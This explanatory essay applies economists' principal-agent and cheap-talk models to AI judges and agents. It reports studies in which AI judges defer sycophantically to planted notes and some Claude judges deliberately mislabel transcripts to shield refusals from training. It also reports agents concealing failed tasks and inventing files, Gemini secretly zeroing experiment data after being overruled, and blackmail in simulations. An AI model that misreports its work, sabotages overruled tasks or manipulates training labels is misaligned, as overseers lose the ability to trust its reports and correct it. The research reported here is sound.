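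Neither judge mentioned a label in its written reasons, which cited qualities such as clarity and completeness. *The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026) then tested six judges and found that they mentioned the source in at most 2 percent of their reasons. On stories, the shift toward the human label ranged from 7 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 45 points for Gemma 3 27B, which mentioned the source only 1.5 percent of the time.

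The format may explain some of these omissions. The prompt asked for a choice followed by a brief reason, so the judges had little room to discuss everything that affected them. An honest judge would also need to mention a label only when it made a difference, so if a label changed seven verdicts in 100, the other 93 explanations could properly leave it out. But this cannot explain why Gemma almost never mentioned the label despite a 45-point shift.

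A judge can mention a label in its reasons even when the label has little effect on its verdict. When Qwen3-235B judged explanations labeled with the author's supposed ethnicity, it mentioned the ethnicity in 46 percent of its reasons, but the labels shifted its choices by only 3 points. When the labels instead gave the date of writing as 1950 or 2025, it mentioned the date 57 percent of the time, and its choices shifted by 32 points toward the newer text. A developer would therefore learn more about a label's effect from swapping the labels than from reading the judge's reasons.

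The low rank of the AI label is some evidence against the idea that AI judges favor other AI systems. GPT-4o strongly preferred AI-written résumé summaries to human-written ones when they were unlabeled, but when they had labels, it leaned toward whichever one was labeled human-written.

### How a stated opinion overrides an answer

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, looked inside models for the point at which a stated opinion starts to determine the answer. They gave seven small models multiple-choice questions from MMLU and added sentences such as "I believe the right answer is B", always naming a wrong option. On average, the models chose that option 63.7 percent of the time, compared with the 25 percent expected from random guessing.

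A language model processes text through a series of layers. Wang and colleagues used a technique called the logit lens to estimate which answer the model would give if it stopped at each layer. They scored each option *x* as

score(*x*) = (*l*ₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ) / (*l*ₘₐₓ − *l*ₘᵢₙ),

where *l*ₓ is the raw value that the model assigns to the option, and *l*ₘᵢₙ and *l*ₘₐₓ are the lowest and highest values among the four options. The model's favorite therefore scores 1 and its least favorite scores 0.

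In the first ten of Llama 3.1 8B's 32 layers, neither the correct answer nor the user's wrong one stood out. Between layers 16 and 19, the model began to favor the correct answer if the prompt contained no opinion, and the user's answer if it did. With the opinion present, the correct answer never gained a strong lead, so the opinion seems to have kept the model from using its stored knowledge rather than reversed a decision it had already made.

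To test for cause and effect, the researchers copied activations between runs with and without the opinion. Copying from a run without the opinion reduced agreement with the wrong answer, while copying in the other direction raised agreement to 47 percent. But for this model they copied activations at the last layer, which is close to copying the answer itself, so the result is weak evidence about where the override begins.

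The user's claimed expertise made little difference. Agreement varied by no more than 4.4 percentage points in any model whether users introduced themselves as beginners or experts, and the activations for the different levels of expertise were very similar. The models were sensitive to some changes in how the prompt described the speaker, though, since they agreed more with "I believe" than with "they believe".

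### Whose opinion counts

Other experiments found that the source's credibility matters a great deal. *A Mechanistic View of Authority Hierarchy in LLM Sycophancy* (Joswin, Medicherla and Mammen, 2026) tested three models of similar size on medical exam questions they normally answered correctly. When a hint attributed a wrong answer to a board-certified physician, accuracy fell to between 15 and 34 percent. The same hint attributed to a first-year medical student had almost no effect.

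Joswin and colleagues conclude that the physician's hint erases the correct answer from the model's later layers. They trained a simple classifier to read the correct answer from the model's activations when there was no hint. In one model, the classifier's accuracy fell from above 90 percent before the critical layer to about 5 percent after it on questions where the hint had changed the answer. But the classifier may have learned to detect the answer the model is about to give, which is also the correct answer on questions the model normally gets right. In that case, the drop would not show erasure. In one example, the model still worked out that a patient's bicarbonate would be low, then chose an option that listed it as high. The judge that found all 200 database records but failed the agent made a similar error.

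Larger models also defer to experts. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions with a note that nine experts, nine friends or nine other language models had all given the same answer. On reading comprehension, the models followed wrong answers from experts 36.5 percent of the time and wrong answers from other language models 16 percent of the time. Friends had about as little influence as language models. Without any note, the models got 10 to 12 percent of these questions wrong, so the opinions of other language models raised the error rate by only a few points.

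The results are easier to reconcile if models treat an expert the user cites differently from a user who claims to be an expert. *Claim Framing as a Driver of LLM Sycophancy* (Seo, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2026) tested 14 models on about 42,000 factual questions, using 21 ways of presenting an opinion. Changing the user's claimed expertise shifted average accuracy by at most 2 percentage points, but attributing a wrong answer to an outside expert reduced accuracy by 16 points compared with no opinion.

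The largest drop, 29 points, came from presenting the wrong answer as a shared view: "We think the answer is X. What do we think the answer is?" This wording may partly have invited the models to repeat the group's answer instead of giving their own. *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering* (2026) reports that several authorities influenced models more than a single authority did, and that a wrong claim had more influence at the end of the prompt than at the beginning.

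These models were answering questions rather than judging someone else's work, but the results fit those of Brown and colleagues, whose notes mostly cited third parties and had the most effect when the third party was an expert. A useful further test would vary the claimed expertise of the person asking for the verdict.

### Where a judge differs from a yes man

The yes man in Prendergast's model gathers evidence, guesses what the boss thinks, and moves his report toward that guess because his pay depends on agreeing with the boss. An AI judge also gathers evidence and moves its verdict toward an opinion, but it usually doesn't have to guess the opinion because it's in the prompt.

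AI judges also defer to different people than a yes man does. A yes man has reason to match the opinion of whoever controls his pay, and an outside expert's opinion matters to him only as evidence of the truth or of what his boss will think. Models give outside experts a lot of weight and seem to be affected little by who will assess them. Seo and colleagues had some users add "I will be evaluating your response" to their opinion, and others add that they always trusted AI expertise. Which statement the users added made almost no difference.

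The judge also receives no reward for agreement when it gives its verdict. Bajaj and Tiganj point out that the models in their experiments faced no social evaluation or personal consequences, and interpret the models' deference to experts as a learned rule of thumb. Human ratings may have rewarded agreement during training, but this could leave a habit of agreeing without any expectation of future reward.

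Some deference is good reasoning, so even the honest analyst in the payroll example gave the director's opinion some weight. Suppose the judge in the database example was 99 percent sure of success and believed that such experts were right nine times out of ten, independently of its own checks. After it read the expert's contrary opinion, its odds of 99 to 1 should have fallen by a factor of nine to 11 to 1, which is still about a 92 percent chance of success. It failed the agent anyway, so on these assumptions it gave the expert far too much weight.

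The two problems also call for different remedies. Telling a yes man to ignore his director's views will achieve little if his pay still depends on matching them. Brown and colleagues added a line to Sonnet 4.6's instructions warning that earlier reviews might be unreliable and telling it not to defer to them. In this test, the share of correct verdicts that the false note overturned fell from 18 percent to 5 percent. But the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected also fell, from 30 percent to 12 percent, so the judge disregarded some useful advice too. The researchers wrote the warning knowing what kind of note the judge would see, and a developer who didn't know might get a weaker result.

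The tendency to condemn good work does not fit simple flattery, in which the judge tries to please people with praise. It fits the behavior of a yes man better, since a yes man will report failure if the boss expects it. But a yes man should be about as willing to report success when the boss expects success, and on four of the five datasets the judges were not. The payroll manager's false report of "on track" makes a director worry about hidden failures. A company that passes reviewers' notes to an AI judge also has to worry that the judge will reject good work.

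## Whether judges respond to what is at stake

A manager who distorts reports out of self-interest should report differently when the incentives change. Researchers test AI judges for this by changing the stated consequences of the verdict while keeping the judged work the same.

### Threats and promises about the judged model

In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three AI judges label the same 1,520 responses as safe or unsafe. The prompts came from HarmBench and WildGuard, two sets of requests that tend to draw out harmful answers, and MT-Bench, a set of ordinary questions. For each set, the researchers assembled good answers, refusals, openly harmful answers and borderline ones. One borderline answer accurately explained which household chemicals react dangerously but gave no safety advice.

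The judges were Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3 and a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. Each judged every response under four sets of instructions, giving 18,240 verdicts in total. One set mentioned no consequences. Another said that models with consistently low scores would be retrained, a third that such models would be permanently shut down, and the last that models with consistently high scores would be deployed to millions of users.

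Gupta and colleagues expected the threat of retraining to make the judges lenient and the threat of shutdown to make them more lenient still. They expected the promise of deployment to make them strict, presumably because a mistake would then do more harm. They measured

shift = percentage flagged as unsafe with the consequence − percentage flagged without it,

so a negative shift means leniency. The largest shift on the two safety collections contradicted their prediction. With the promise of deployment, DeepSeek-R1 flagged 23.3 percent of the borderline HarmBench answers, down from 33.1 percent.

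The table gives the average shift in percentage points across the three judges and four kinds of response, calculated from the study's detailed results.

| Stated consequence | Expected effect | HarmBench | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low scores lead to retraining | Lenient | −3.2 | −1.1 |
| Low scores lead to shutdown | Very lenient | −2.0 | −0.7 |
| High scores lead to deployment | Strict | −2.8 | +0.4 |

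Gupta and colleagues report larger averages for the two collections together, from −2.2 to −3.5 points depending on the judge and the consequence. Their detailed results give −0.3 to −2.6.

They also report that 58 of the 72 combinations of judge, collection, response type and consequence showed leniency, but this count includes combinations that did not change. In the detailed results, the share of flagged responses fell in 46 combinations, stayed the same in 10 and rose in 16. Six of the 10 unchanged combinations involved refusals that Qwen had never flagged, so it could not become more lenient on them. Falls clearly outnumbered rises on HarmBench (30 to 3), but not on WildGuard (16 to 13).

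Chance could make the pattern look more consistent than it is, because all three consequences are compared with the same baseline run. If a judge happened to flag unusually many responses in that run, it would appear lenient under every consequence. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) found that when a judge was rerun with nothing altered, 21.2 percent of its outcomes on individual prompts changed, although the overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points. That judge compared pairs of answers, so the rate may differ for safety labels.

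Even a real shift would be hard to attribute to the consequences. Each consequence came with a remark about the setting, such as that the evaluation was a "critical safety audit", and no version included the remark alone. High scores also benefited the judged model in all three cases, so a judge that favored that model would be lenient each time, including when high scores led to deployment. Prendergast and Topel's supervisors similarly inflate a favorite's rating more when more pay depends on it.

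Other details count against favoritism. The threat of shutdown had a smaller average effect than the threat of retraining, although shutdown is the more serious consequence for the judged model. On MT-Bench, Qwen and DeepSeek-V3 flagged flawed answers less often under all three consequences but flagged refusals more often. A judge favoring the judged model would have flagged both less often.

The researchers also searched DeepSeek-R1's written reasoning for signs that it had considered the consequences, and reported none in 4,560 verdicts. They concluded that reading a judge's reasoning would not expose the bias. But their search terms included "consequence", "production" and "permanently". These words should turn up occasionally in thousands of discussions of harmful requests, so the search may not have worked.

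All three judges are now well behind the best models. None of the consequences fell on the judge itself, so the experiment tests at most whether a judge responds to consequences for another model.

### Reversing the consequence

A stronger test would make the honest verdict harmful in one version and beneficial in another. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) did this in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, using 18 transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused an instruction from its operator, the person or company directing it. In ten, the operator wanted help with experiments designed to distress AI systems, and in the other eight, with mass surveillance or political classification of citizens.

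The judge had to label each transcript "compliant" or "non-compliant", depending on whether the model had followed its operator's instructions. Since the model had refused, the correct label was "non-compliant". One version of the prompt stated that developers would use non-compliant transcripts to discourage similar behavior in future models, so an honest label would help train away the refusal. A second version stated that they would use compliant transcripts for this purpose, so an honest label would protect the refusal. A third version did not mention any use for the labels.

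Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label in 74.4 percent of 90 verdicts when an honest label would count against the refusal, 18.9 percent when the prompt gave no use for the labels, and 3.3 percent when an honest label would protect the refusal. For Claude Mythos Preview, the figures were 85.6, 27.8 and 16.7 percent. The transcripts were the same each time, so these judges were responding to the stated use of the label.

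Judges from other companies mislabeled far fewer transcripts in the first version, ranging from 1.1 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 14.4 percent for Kimi K2.6. This comparison may be unfair to Claude because Lynch and colleagues chose refusals that Claude models tend to consider morally important, and did not search as hard for cases that would matter to other models.

The judges may have partly misunderstood the question. A judge told that developers will discourage "non-compliant" behavior could infer that the label is meant for bad behavior and doesn't cover a principled refusal. This misunderstanding would also produce the reversal. To reduce the ambiguity, Lynch and colleagues added a definition stating that any refusal, even an ethical one, was non-compliant. Mythos Preview's rate of wrong labels then fell from 85.6 percent to 6.7 percent.

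But confusion cannot explain several other results. With the stricter definition, Mythos Preview gave no valid label in 75.6 percent of verdicts, and most of the Claude judges' responses without a valid label were deliberate refusals to label. Some judges also wrote that an accurate label would train future models to obey harmful orders. In a separate test with the original definition, the researchers let the judges decline to label. Most Claude judges usually declined, but Opus 4.8 still chose the wrong label 16.7 percent of the time and Sonnet 4.6 26.7 percent of the time. When an accurate label would protect the refusal of harmful orders, no Claude judge chose the wrong label more than 3.3 percent of the time.

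The effect also appeared in longer tasks. Lynch and colleagues had models run a simulated test of another model, write a report and label the tested model's behavior. When a non-compliant label would count against the refusal, Claude Opus 4.6 mislabeled all ten of its runs, Sonnet 4.6 mislabeled seven of ten, and GPT-5.4 mislabeled none. When the consequence was reversed, none of the three models mislabeled any runs. In one case, Opus 4.6 accurately described a refusal in its report and then labeled the tested model compliant.

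These Claude judges pass the tests of direction and stakes, although they stood to gain nothing like pay. They resemble a manager who thinks an employee was right to disobey an order and records that the employee followed it, to protect the employee from punishment. The director still receives a false report, just as if the manager had lied to protect a bonus.

Some judges may have had a more personal stake. The prompt described the labels as part of the training process at the judge's own company, but didn't specify whether the judge itself would learn from them. In its reasoning, Opus 4.8 sometimes treated the labels as affecting itself, and once described an honest label as "manipulating my own development". Other judges objected only to what future models would learn.

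Researchers have studied personal stakes more directly in AI agents than in judges. In the simulations for Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment*, models from every tested developer sometimes blackmailed officials or leaked secrets when this was the only way to avoid replacement or achieve their goals. Lynch and colleagues note that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the blackmail tests. In these studies, nobody told a judge that it would be replaced if it gave an honest verdict.

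### Paying to help somebody else

In firms, a manager may skimp on effort as well as distort reports. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested whether AI agents do so when the effort mainly benefits others. In this game, an agent can answer an easy question for 0.35 points, or give up those points and pay a cost *k* to discover a danger facing its partner. If it pays, the pair earns a team reward worth 1 point, of which the agent receives a share *α*. Paying is therefore in the agent's private interest only when

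*α* > 0.35 + *k*.

Suppose the cost is 0.10 and the agent's share is 30 percent. By protecting its partner, the agent earns 0.30 points but gives up 0.45, a net loss of 0.15, while the pair as a whole gains 0.55. An agent that considered only its own score would leave its partner in danger.

Each model made 3,015 such decisions, with scripted partners who always made good use of the information. For three models, Malenfant found the share at which the model began to pay more than half the time, and compared it with the formula. The average error was 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nvidia's Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol never paid when it would lose 0.05 points overall by doing so, and always paid when it would gain 0.05.

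Anthropic's Fable 5 helped its partner in 97.9 percent of the decisions where helping would lose it points, and Opus 4.8 did so in 46.3 percent. Both models correctly identified the more profitable option in every comprehension check, so the results don't reflect a misunderstanding of the rules. Some of their written explanations gave the reason as keeping their partner from making an unsafe choice. Opus 4.8 helped more often when the loss was larger, which is the opposite of what simple self-interest would produce. It helped in only 14.8 percent of the decisions where it would lose 0.05 points.

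Fable 5 was much less generous when the partners were not scripted, so its willingness to help seems to depend on the setup. In this version of the game, its rate of paying fell from 55.6 percent when the information was free to 5.6 percent at a cost of 0.15.

The experiment shows that stated incentives can change how hard an AI agent works for others. It is weaker evidence that the agents want anything, because the score was part of the task. GPT-5.6 Sol may have maximized its points because it thought that was the assignment, as a person would in a board game. A company could still use such points to influence an agent's effort, but it would have to tell the agent what earns them.

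### Hiding a failed task

AI agents also conceal failures when nobody has offered them points. In *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 11 models 200 tasks, each with an obstacle that made it impossible to complete as asked. The user could see only the final report. The researchers counted a report as deceptive if it implied more success than the agent had achieved, whether or not the agent intended to mislead.

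| Obstacle | Behavior the agent concealed | Average rate |
|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading a file was broken | Answered without reporting the failure | 62.5% |
| The file lacked the necessary information | Answered without reporting the gap | 76.4% |
| The file was unreadable, but a similar one was nearby | Used the other file without disclosing it | 53.6% |
| The agent had no tool for downloading a file | Did not report the failed download | 72.1% |
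| The file did not exist online | Did not report the failed download | 60.7% |

In the last two kinds of task, agents invented a file and passed it off as the real one in 22.3 percent and 45.0 percent of cases. Some logs show that the agent had noticed the problem. One agent recorded that it had found no dose for a drug, then reported a specific dose anyway. GPT-5 never concealed a missing online file, but it hid a broken file reader 62.5 percent of the time. GPT-5 also graded all the reports, including its own.

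These agents behaved much like the payroll manager who writes "on track", but the prompts promised no reward for success and no punishment for failure. Guo and colleagues suggest that training favors answers that look complete, and that agents treat an error message as a minor obstacle. Unreported failures became less common when the researchers stopped requiring a fixed answer format, such as multiple choice. GLM-4.5's rate fell from 87.5 to 52.5 percent, and Kimi K2's from 95.0 to 72.5 percent. Some concealment may happen because the required format leaves no obvious place to admit failure.

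Telling agents not to guess and to report any problem also reduced concealment, from 64–83 percent to 25–50 percent across the three models tested. Agents faced no penalty for ignoring the instruction, so one determined to lie would have had little reason to obey it. Much of the concealment therefore looks like a default that a clear request can override, although a large part remained.

One case in Lynch and colleagues' study looks more like deliberate deception. In a simulated research company, Gemini 3.1 Pro objected to an experiment that would alter another model, and the project leader overruled it. Gemini then secretly replaced the experiment's key data with zeros and reported a successful run. It admitted the change only when the leader asked directly. Gemini intervened secretly in 11 of 20 runs, while the other 11 models did so once in 220 runs combined.

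Gemini wrote in its reasoning that it chose secrecy because colleagues would notice if it canceled the job and would probably restart it. This is hidden action, but the motive was an objection to the experiment rather than any gain for Gemini. In 12 of the 20 runs, Gemini also wrote that the situation might be a test, so it may behave differently in real work.

### Training as the incentive

An economist could reply that these experiments change only the prompt, so they miss the incentives that shaped the model during training. In training, developers adjust a model's parameters to make highly rated behavior more likely. If people rate agreeable answers highly, the model becomes agreeable for much the same reason that managers become agreeable in a firm that promotes yes men.

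The best-known evidence for this reply dates from 2023. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, examined 15,000 pairs of answers in which human raters had picked the more helpful one. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and whether they matched the user's views. The researchers then estimated the effect of each feature with the model

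probability that raters prefer A = *σ*(*α*₁*φ*₁ + *α*₂*φ*₂ + … + *α*₂₃*φ*₂₃),

where *σ* is again the logistic function. Each *φ* is 1 if answer A has more of the feature, −1 if B has more and 0 if they are equal, and each *α* is the strength of the raters' preference for that feature.

Matching the user's views was consistently one of the best predictors of which answer the raters chose. But no single feature changed the probability of an answer being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, and the raters also preferred truthful answers. When Sharma and colleagues selected answers more strongly according to a model of such ratings, some forms of sycophancy increased and others decreased.

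Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found an even narrower effect because they separated justified from unjustified agreement. They calculated how often the preferred answer was more agreeable than the rejected one, minus how often it was less agreeable. The difference was 10.6 points in the dataset that Sharma and colleagues used, 8.6 points in votes from Chatbot Arena, and 1.5 points in a dataset that sampled raters from five countries. In all three, the two answers were most often equally agreeable.

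Raters often preferred agreement when the user was right, and rewarding agreement in those cases is not a mistake. When users made invalid moral or interpersonal claims, the results differed between the collections. Chatbot Arena voters favored the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points, while raters in the five-country collection slightly favored the less agreeable one. Even justified rewards could lead a model to agree with users who are wrong, if it learns to associate agreement with reward.

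AI judges can also supply the reward in training, as when Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small Llama model on an AI judge's scores. Some scoring guides emphasized values such as supportiveness and social harmony, while matching guides played them down. After 1,000 training steps, the guides that emphasized these values had produced 2.95 points more inappropriate agreement than the matching guides. The researchers had picked 20 values likely to have this effect. When they picked values at random, some increased agreement and others reduced it. Training can therefore create sycophancy, though the effect in this experiment was small.

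### Past rewards and expected ones

Rewards do shape models, but past and expected rewards have different effects. A behavior that training has built into a model's parameters should continue after the rewards stop, until further training changes it.

The same distinction exists in firms. Suppose a company has promoted its most optimistic project managers for 20 years. Some of them may hide delays to win the next promotion. Others may sincerely underestimate delays, and have their jobs because the company kept choosing people who do. If the company ended promotions tomorrow, the first group would become more candid, but the second would continue to underestimate delays.

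In Malenfant's study, a model kept behaving in a way that was no longer rewarded. An automatic procedure repeatedly rewrote the instructions for the model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise its score in the two-agent game. Team success rose from 22.2 percent to 100 percent, while the share of cases in which the model paid to discover the danger fell from 51.1 percent to 0.3 percent. In the training examples, the dangerous option always had the highest visible value, so the new instructions allowed the model to avoid it without paying. Malenfant then broke this pattern without changing the instructions, and success fell to 12.5 percent. When Malenfant reversed the pattern, making the lowest-valued option dangerous, success fell to zero. An agent that expected to earn points by paying for the information could have started paying again.

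Most of the biases in AI judges resemble this leftover behavior. Some judges deferred to a false expert's note, and some rated their own code too highly, even though the prompts offered no reward for either. Those experiments did not vary the reward, so they cannot rule out that a model behaves as though it were still in training. In *Context Over Content*, threats and promises had similar effects on HarmBench and no consistent effect on WildGuard, which gives little reason to think that the judges were calculating a benefit.

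The Claude judges in Lynch and colleagues' experiment differ in that they changed their labels when the consequences changed. Training may explain why they value certain refusals, as experience may explain why a manager values promotion, but at least some of them considered the consequences when choosing a label. A judge can therefore be influenced by both past selection and concern for future consequences.

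If a judge is responding to expected consequences, a developer can change or conceal how its labels are used. If it is following a trained habit, neither will help, and the developer will need to retrain it, replace it or rewrite its instructions. A developer may need to combine these remedies, because Mythos Preview still mislabeled 27.8 percent of the transcripts when the prompt gave no use for the labels, and its reasons in such cases were usually about the definition of compliance.

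### How far principal-agent theory applies

Rauba and colleagues argue that researchers should treat systems of AI agents as principal-agent problems. They point out that economists already have names for behavior that AI researchers have recently described. A model that secretly works against its instructions is a case of moral hazard. A model that behaves well until it gains trust or wider use, so it can pursue its own aims later, is a case of adverse selection. Using the older terms would let AI researchers draw on decades of work on monitoring, screening and incentives.

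Economists' models usually assume that agents choose whatever benefits them most, though people often don't. Rauba and colleagues argue that the assumption suits AI agents better, because developers explicitly train them to optimize an objective. But a model trained to earn a high score does not necessarily try to earn one. Muse Spark, for example, learned a shortcut that worked during training and kept using it after it stopped working.

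Another objection is that better technology could let a supervising AI see everything its agents do. Rauba and colleagues answer that a supervisor would have little reason to delegate if it had to review every step. This reply is strong whether or not the agent has interests.

They concede that it is unclear what counts as a contract between a person and a model, and suggest treating a model's public release as the moment of hiring. A model that hides its true character before release would then resemble a used-car seller who hides a fault, and one that withholds information afterward would resemble an employee who shirks.

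Applying economic models to AI judges raises other difficulties. Economists usually assume that the principal knows every action the agent could take, even if the principal cannot see which one it takes. However, the research team in the Gemini simulation had not anticipated that an agent would replace its data with zeros. Most economic models also assume the principal is at least as capable as the agent and that courts will enforce the contract. The models' conclusions can change with small details of the task, so a result about sales managers may be of little help in understanding AI judges.

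Paying an AI judge is also a problem, because a judge that returns one verdict and stops cannot save or spend anything. An agent that runs for months might value computing power in place of wages. Rauba and colleagues divide remedies into rules that limit what an agent can do and rules that reward or penalize it. Limits can work even if the agent values nothing, but rewards work only if it values something or at least treats points as its goal, as GPT-5.6 Sol seemed to do.

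A developer can also limit the information a judge is given. Lynch and colleagues had already omitted from the prompt how the labels would be used. When they also removed its remaining reference to a training process, Opus 4.7's rate of wrong labels fell from 25.6 to 8.9 percent, but three other Claude judges showed no clear change. Withholding information may also become less effective as models get better at inferring the purpose of a task.

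## How distorted reports travel up a firm

The payroll manager's status report may pass through a program head and a division head before the director reads it. If each of them softens the bad news, very little of it may reach the director. Economists' models show how this can happen, but also how self-interested people can pass a report up a long chain without further loss.

### A fixed loss at every link

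In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) blamed accumulated losses of this kind for limiting how large a firm can grow. He defined control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively carries out. A firm with *n* levels has *n* − 1 links between them, so if every link preserves the same fraction, the share that survives is

control = *a*^(*n* − 1).

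If *a* is 0.9, a firm with five levels, and therefore four links, keeps 66 percent. With ten links, it would keep 35 percent. Darapaneni and colleagues' formula for chains of AI agents is the same calculation but gives the share lost.

In Williamson's account, facts deteriorate as they move up a firm and instructions deteriorate as they move down, even if nobody is selfish. Williamson drew on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett's experiments with messages passed along a line of people. In one, 18 people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the last version was recognizably a cat. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes Williamson's view that control loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superiors' objectives, and all the more when they don't.

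Even in this model, a longer chain can be better. Suppose a firm has 100 workers. If each manager supervises ten people, the firm needs three levels, and if each supervises five, it needs four. Managers with fewer subordinates can spend more time on each. If that raises the surviving fraction from 0.85 to 0.92 per link, the shorter chain keeps 72 percent over its two links and the longer one keeps 78 percent over its three.

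The formula also assumes that nobody corrects errors made lower down. Marris and Mueller (1980) disagreed and built a model in which effective monitoring lets organizations grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject their model because a copy cannot be more faithful than the original. That objection holds for a division head who has only the report from below, but one who can also read the test logs, which are the original, can correct the report.

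### Slants that superiors expect

Downs (1964), in *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, added self-interest to the explanation. He held that officials inevitably distort what they tell their superiors, and that under many common conditions the distortions build up from level to level. People at the top then get a picture that is too optimistic and too close to what they already believed and wanted.

Superiors can prevent some of this distortion by discounting reports they expect to be slanted. Suppose the payroll software is ten weeks late and three successive managers each take two weeks off the delay. If everyone believes the figure from below, the director hears four weeks. If the second and third managers first add back the two weeks the previous manager removed, the director hears eight weeks, adds two, and gets the right answer. The slants accumulate only if someone in the chain doesn't know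 about them or can't tell how large they are.

Downs recommended that people at the top use duplicate channels and ways of bypassing middle managers to find out how much the official channel distorts reports. He considered these checks necessary even though they look wasteful.

He also expected officials to want different things. "Climbers" seek power, income and prestige, "conservers" seek security and convenience, and "zealots" promote a favorite policy. A chain may therefore contain people who want to steer the director in opposite ways. Officials may also change their reports once they expect a superior to discount them, which the ten-week delay example leaves out.

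### Passing on claims that cost nothing

In *Hierarchical cheap talk*, Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada (2013) extended the earlier budget model, in which lying carries no penalty, to chains of people who all care about the decision. They first studied pure equilibria, in which nobody chooses messages at random.

In the budget example, a payroll manager who wanted $100,000 too much could credibly report only "small", which led to a grant of $150,000, or "large", which led to one of $650,000. Suppose the manager has to report through a division head, who wants $200,000 more than the director's ideal grant. On hearing "small", the division head knows only that the need averages $150,000, and so would like a grant of $350,000. The small grant is $200,000 below that and the large one is $300,000 above it, so the division head passes on "small".

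A division head who wanted to spend over $250,000 more than the director would change every "small" to "large", and the director would learn nothing. The director would also learn nothing from one who wanted to spend over $250,000 less and always said "small". A division head between these limits would repeat what the manager said.

The example illustrates three results that Ambrus and colleagues proved for pure equilibria. Making an intermediary more biased can only reduce the information that gets through, since it can push that person past a limit but never back inside one. The order of the intermediaries makes no difference, because each hears the same word and chooses between the same two grants. A chain never does better than direct communication, because intermediaries who merely repeat the manager's words leave the manager's incentives unchanged.

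The length of the chain makes no difference either. Twenty division heads with a bias of $200,000 each would pass on everything the manager reported, while a single one with a bias of $800,000 would let nothing through. Intermediaries can also be more biased than the original source and still pass on information. A manager with a bias of $250,000 could tell the director nothing, but a division head with the same bias would still pass on "small", because the division head has heard only that vague word, not the exact need.

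Parallel channels can keep a report accurate when a single channel would distort it. In an example from Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada's *Supplementary appendix to the paper Hierarchical cheap talk* (2011), the source sends the same message to two intermediaries, each with a bias equivalent to $800,000 here. If their accounts differ, the director assumes that the need is zero and grants nothing. Neither intermediary gains by changing "small" to "large" alone, so both pass on "small". This supports Downs's case for duplicate channels, although the arrangement would fail if the two intermediaries agreed to tell the same lie.

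### When a biased intermediary helps

All three results can fail if an intermediary sometimes changes the message at random. Suppose the payroll manager wants $300,000 more than the director would grant, a bias too large for the manager to communicate anything directly. The division head wants to spend $100,000 less than the director. The formulas in Ambrus and colleagues' appendix then give the following equilibrium.

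The manager says "small" if the need is below $200,000 and "large" otherwise. The division head always relays "small" unchanged but changes "large" to "small" 37.5 percent of the time. The director knows this, so he infers an average need of $400,000 from "small" and $600,000 from "large", and grants those amounts.

The manager has no reason to exaggerate. A manager who needs $150,000 wants $450,000, which is closer to $400,000 than to $600,000. If the division head passed on messages faithfully, "small" would bring only $100,000, and the same manager would say "large". The division head's interference gives the manager less to lose by admitting to a small need.

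The division head is also content. After a report of "large", the average need is $600,000 and the division head would like to grant $500,000. That is halfway between the two grants, so the division head is equally happy to send either message.

With amounts in millions, the director's expected squared error falls from 0.083 with no information to 0.073. This modest gain depends on the division head's bias, because an unbiased division head would repeat "large" faithfully and the manager would go back to exaggerating.

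The order of intermediaries can matter too. Suppose the chain also includes a program head who wants to spend $200,000 more than the director. If the program head comes before the division head, both words still get through, because a program head who hears "small" would like a grant of $300,000 and prefers a certain $400,000 to the risk of $600,000. But if the program head comes last, "small" already means an average need of $400,000, so the program head wants $600,000 and says "large" every time.

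Ambrus and colleagues explain how a manager could lie exactly 37.5 percent of the time, which may seem unlikely, without choosing at random. If the others are slightly unsure how frugal the division head is, the more frugal kind can always say "small" and the less frugal kind always "large". To everyone else, this looks much like random choice.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that mediation helps. In *Mediated Talk*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2019) compared direct and mediated communication in a laboratory and found that payoffs were moderately higher with mediation. Senders revealed more than the theory predicted in the early rounds of direct talk, and less than predicted throughout mediated talk.

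An intermediary can also help by combining several people's information. *Designing Communication Hierarchies* (Migrow, 2018) considers two experts who each see one noisy signal, either 0 or 1, about a quantity between 0 and 1. Both want the manager's estimate to be too high by *b*. If they report separately, both are honest only when *b* is at most 1/8. If only one expert reports, the limit rises only to 1/6.

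If one expert instead reports to the other, who tells the manager only whether both signals were 0, both experts report honestly for biases up to 3/16. The manager's estimate is 1/4 if both signals were 0 and 5/8 otherwise, so a lie would move it by 3/8, which is further than either expert wants. For biases between 1/8 and 3/16, the manager does better with this chain than with two direct reports.

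### When the first person does all the concealing

In *Hierarchical Bayesian Persuasion* (Mahzoon, 2022), each person commits in advance to a reporting rule, such as "warn the boss whenever a test fails", whereas in the models discussed so far people could choose what to say after learning the facts. Each person can see the rules that people lower down have chosen. Only the first person observes the facts, and everyone else can blur or drop information but cannot add any.

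Mahzoon proved that any equilibrium of this game has an equivalent in which the first person does all the concealing and the others pass on everything they receive. Suppose a test lead would report ten problems and the division head would remove six. The test lead could instead leave out the same six from the start. The division head would then have no reason to remove more, having already chosen to pass on the other four when all ten were available.

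An auditor who compared what each manager received with what they passed on could therefore find no distortion above the first level, even though the higher managers' preferences would have determined what the first person left out.

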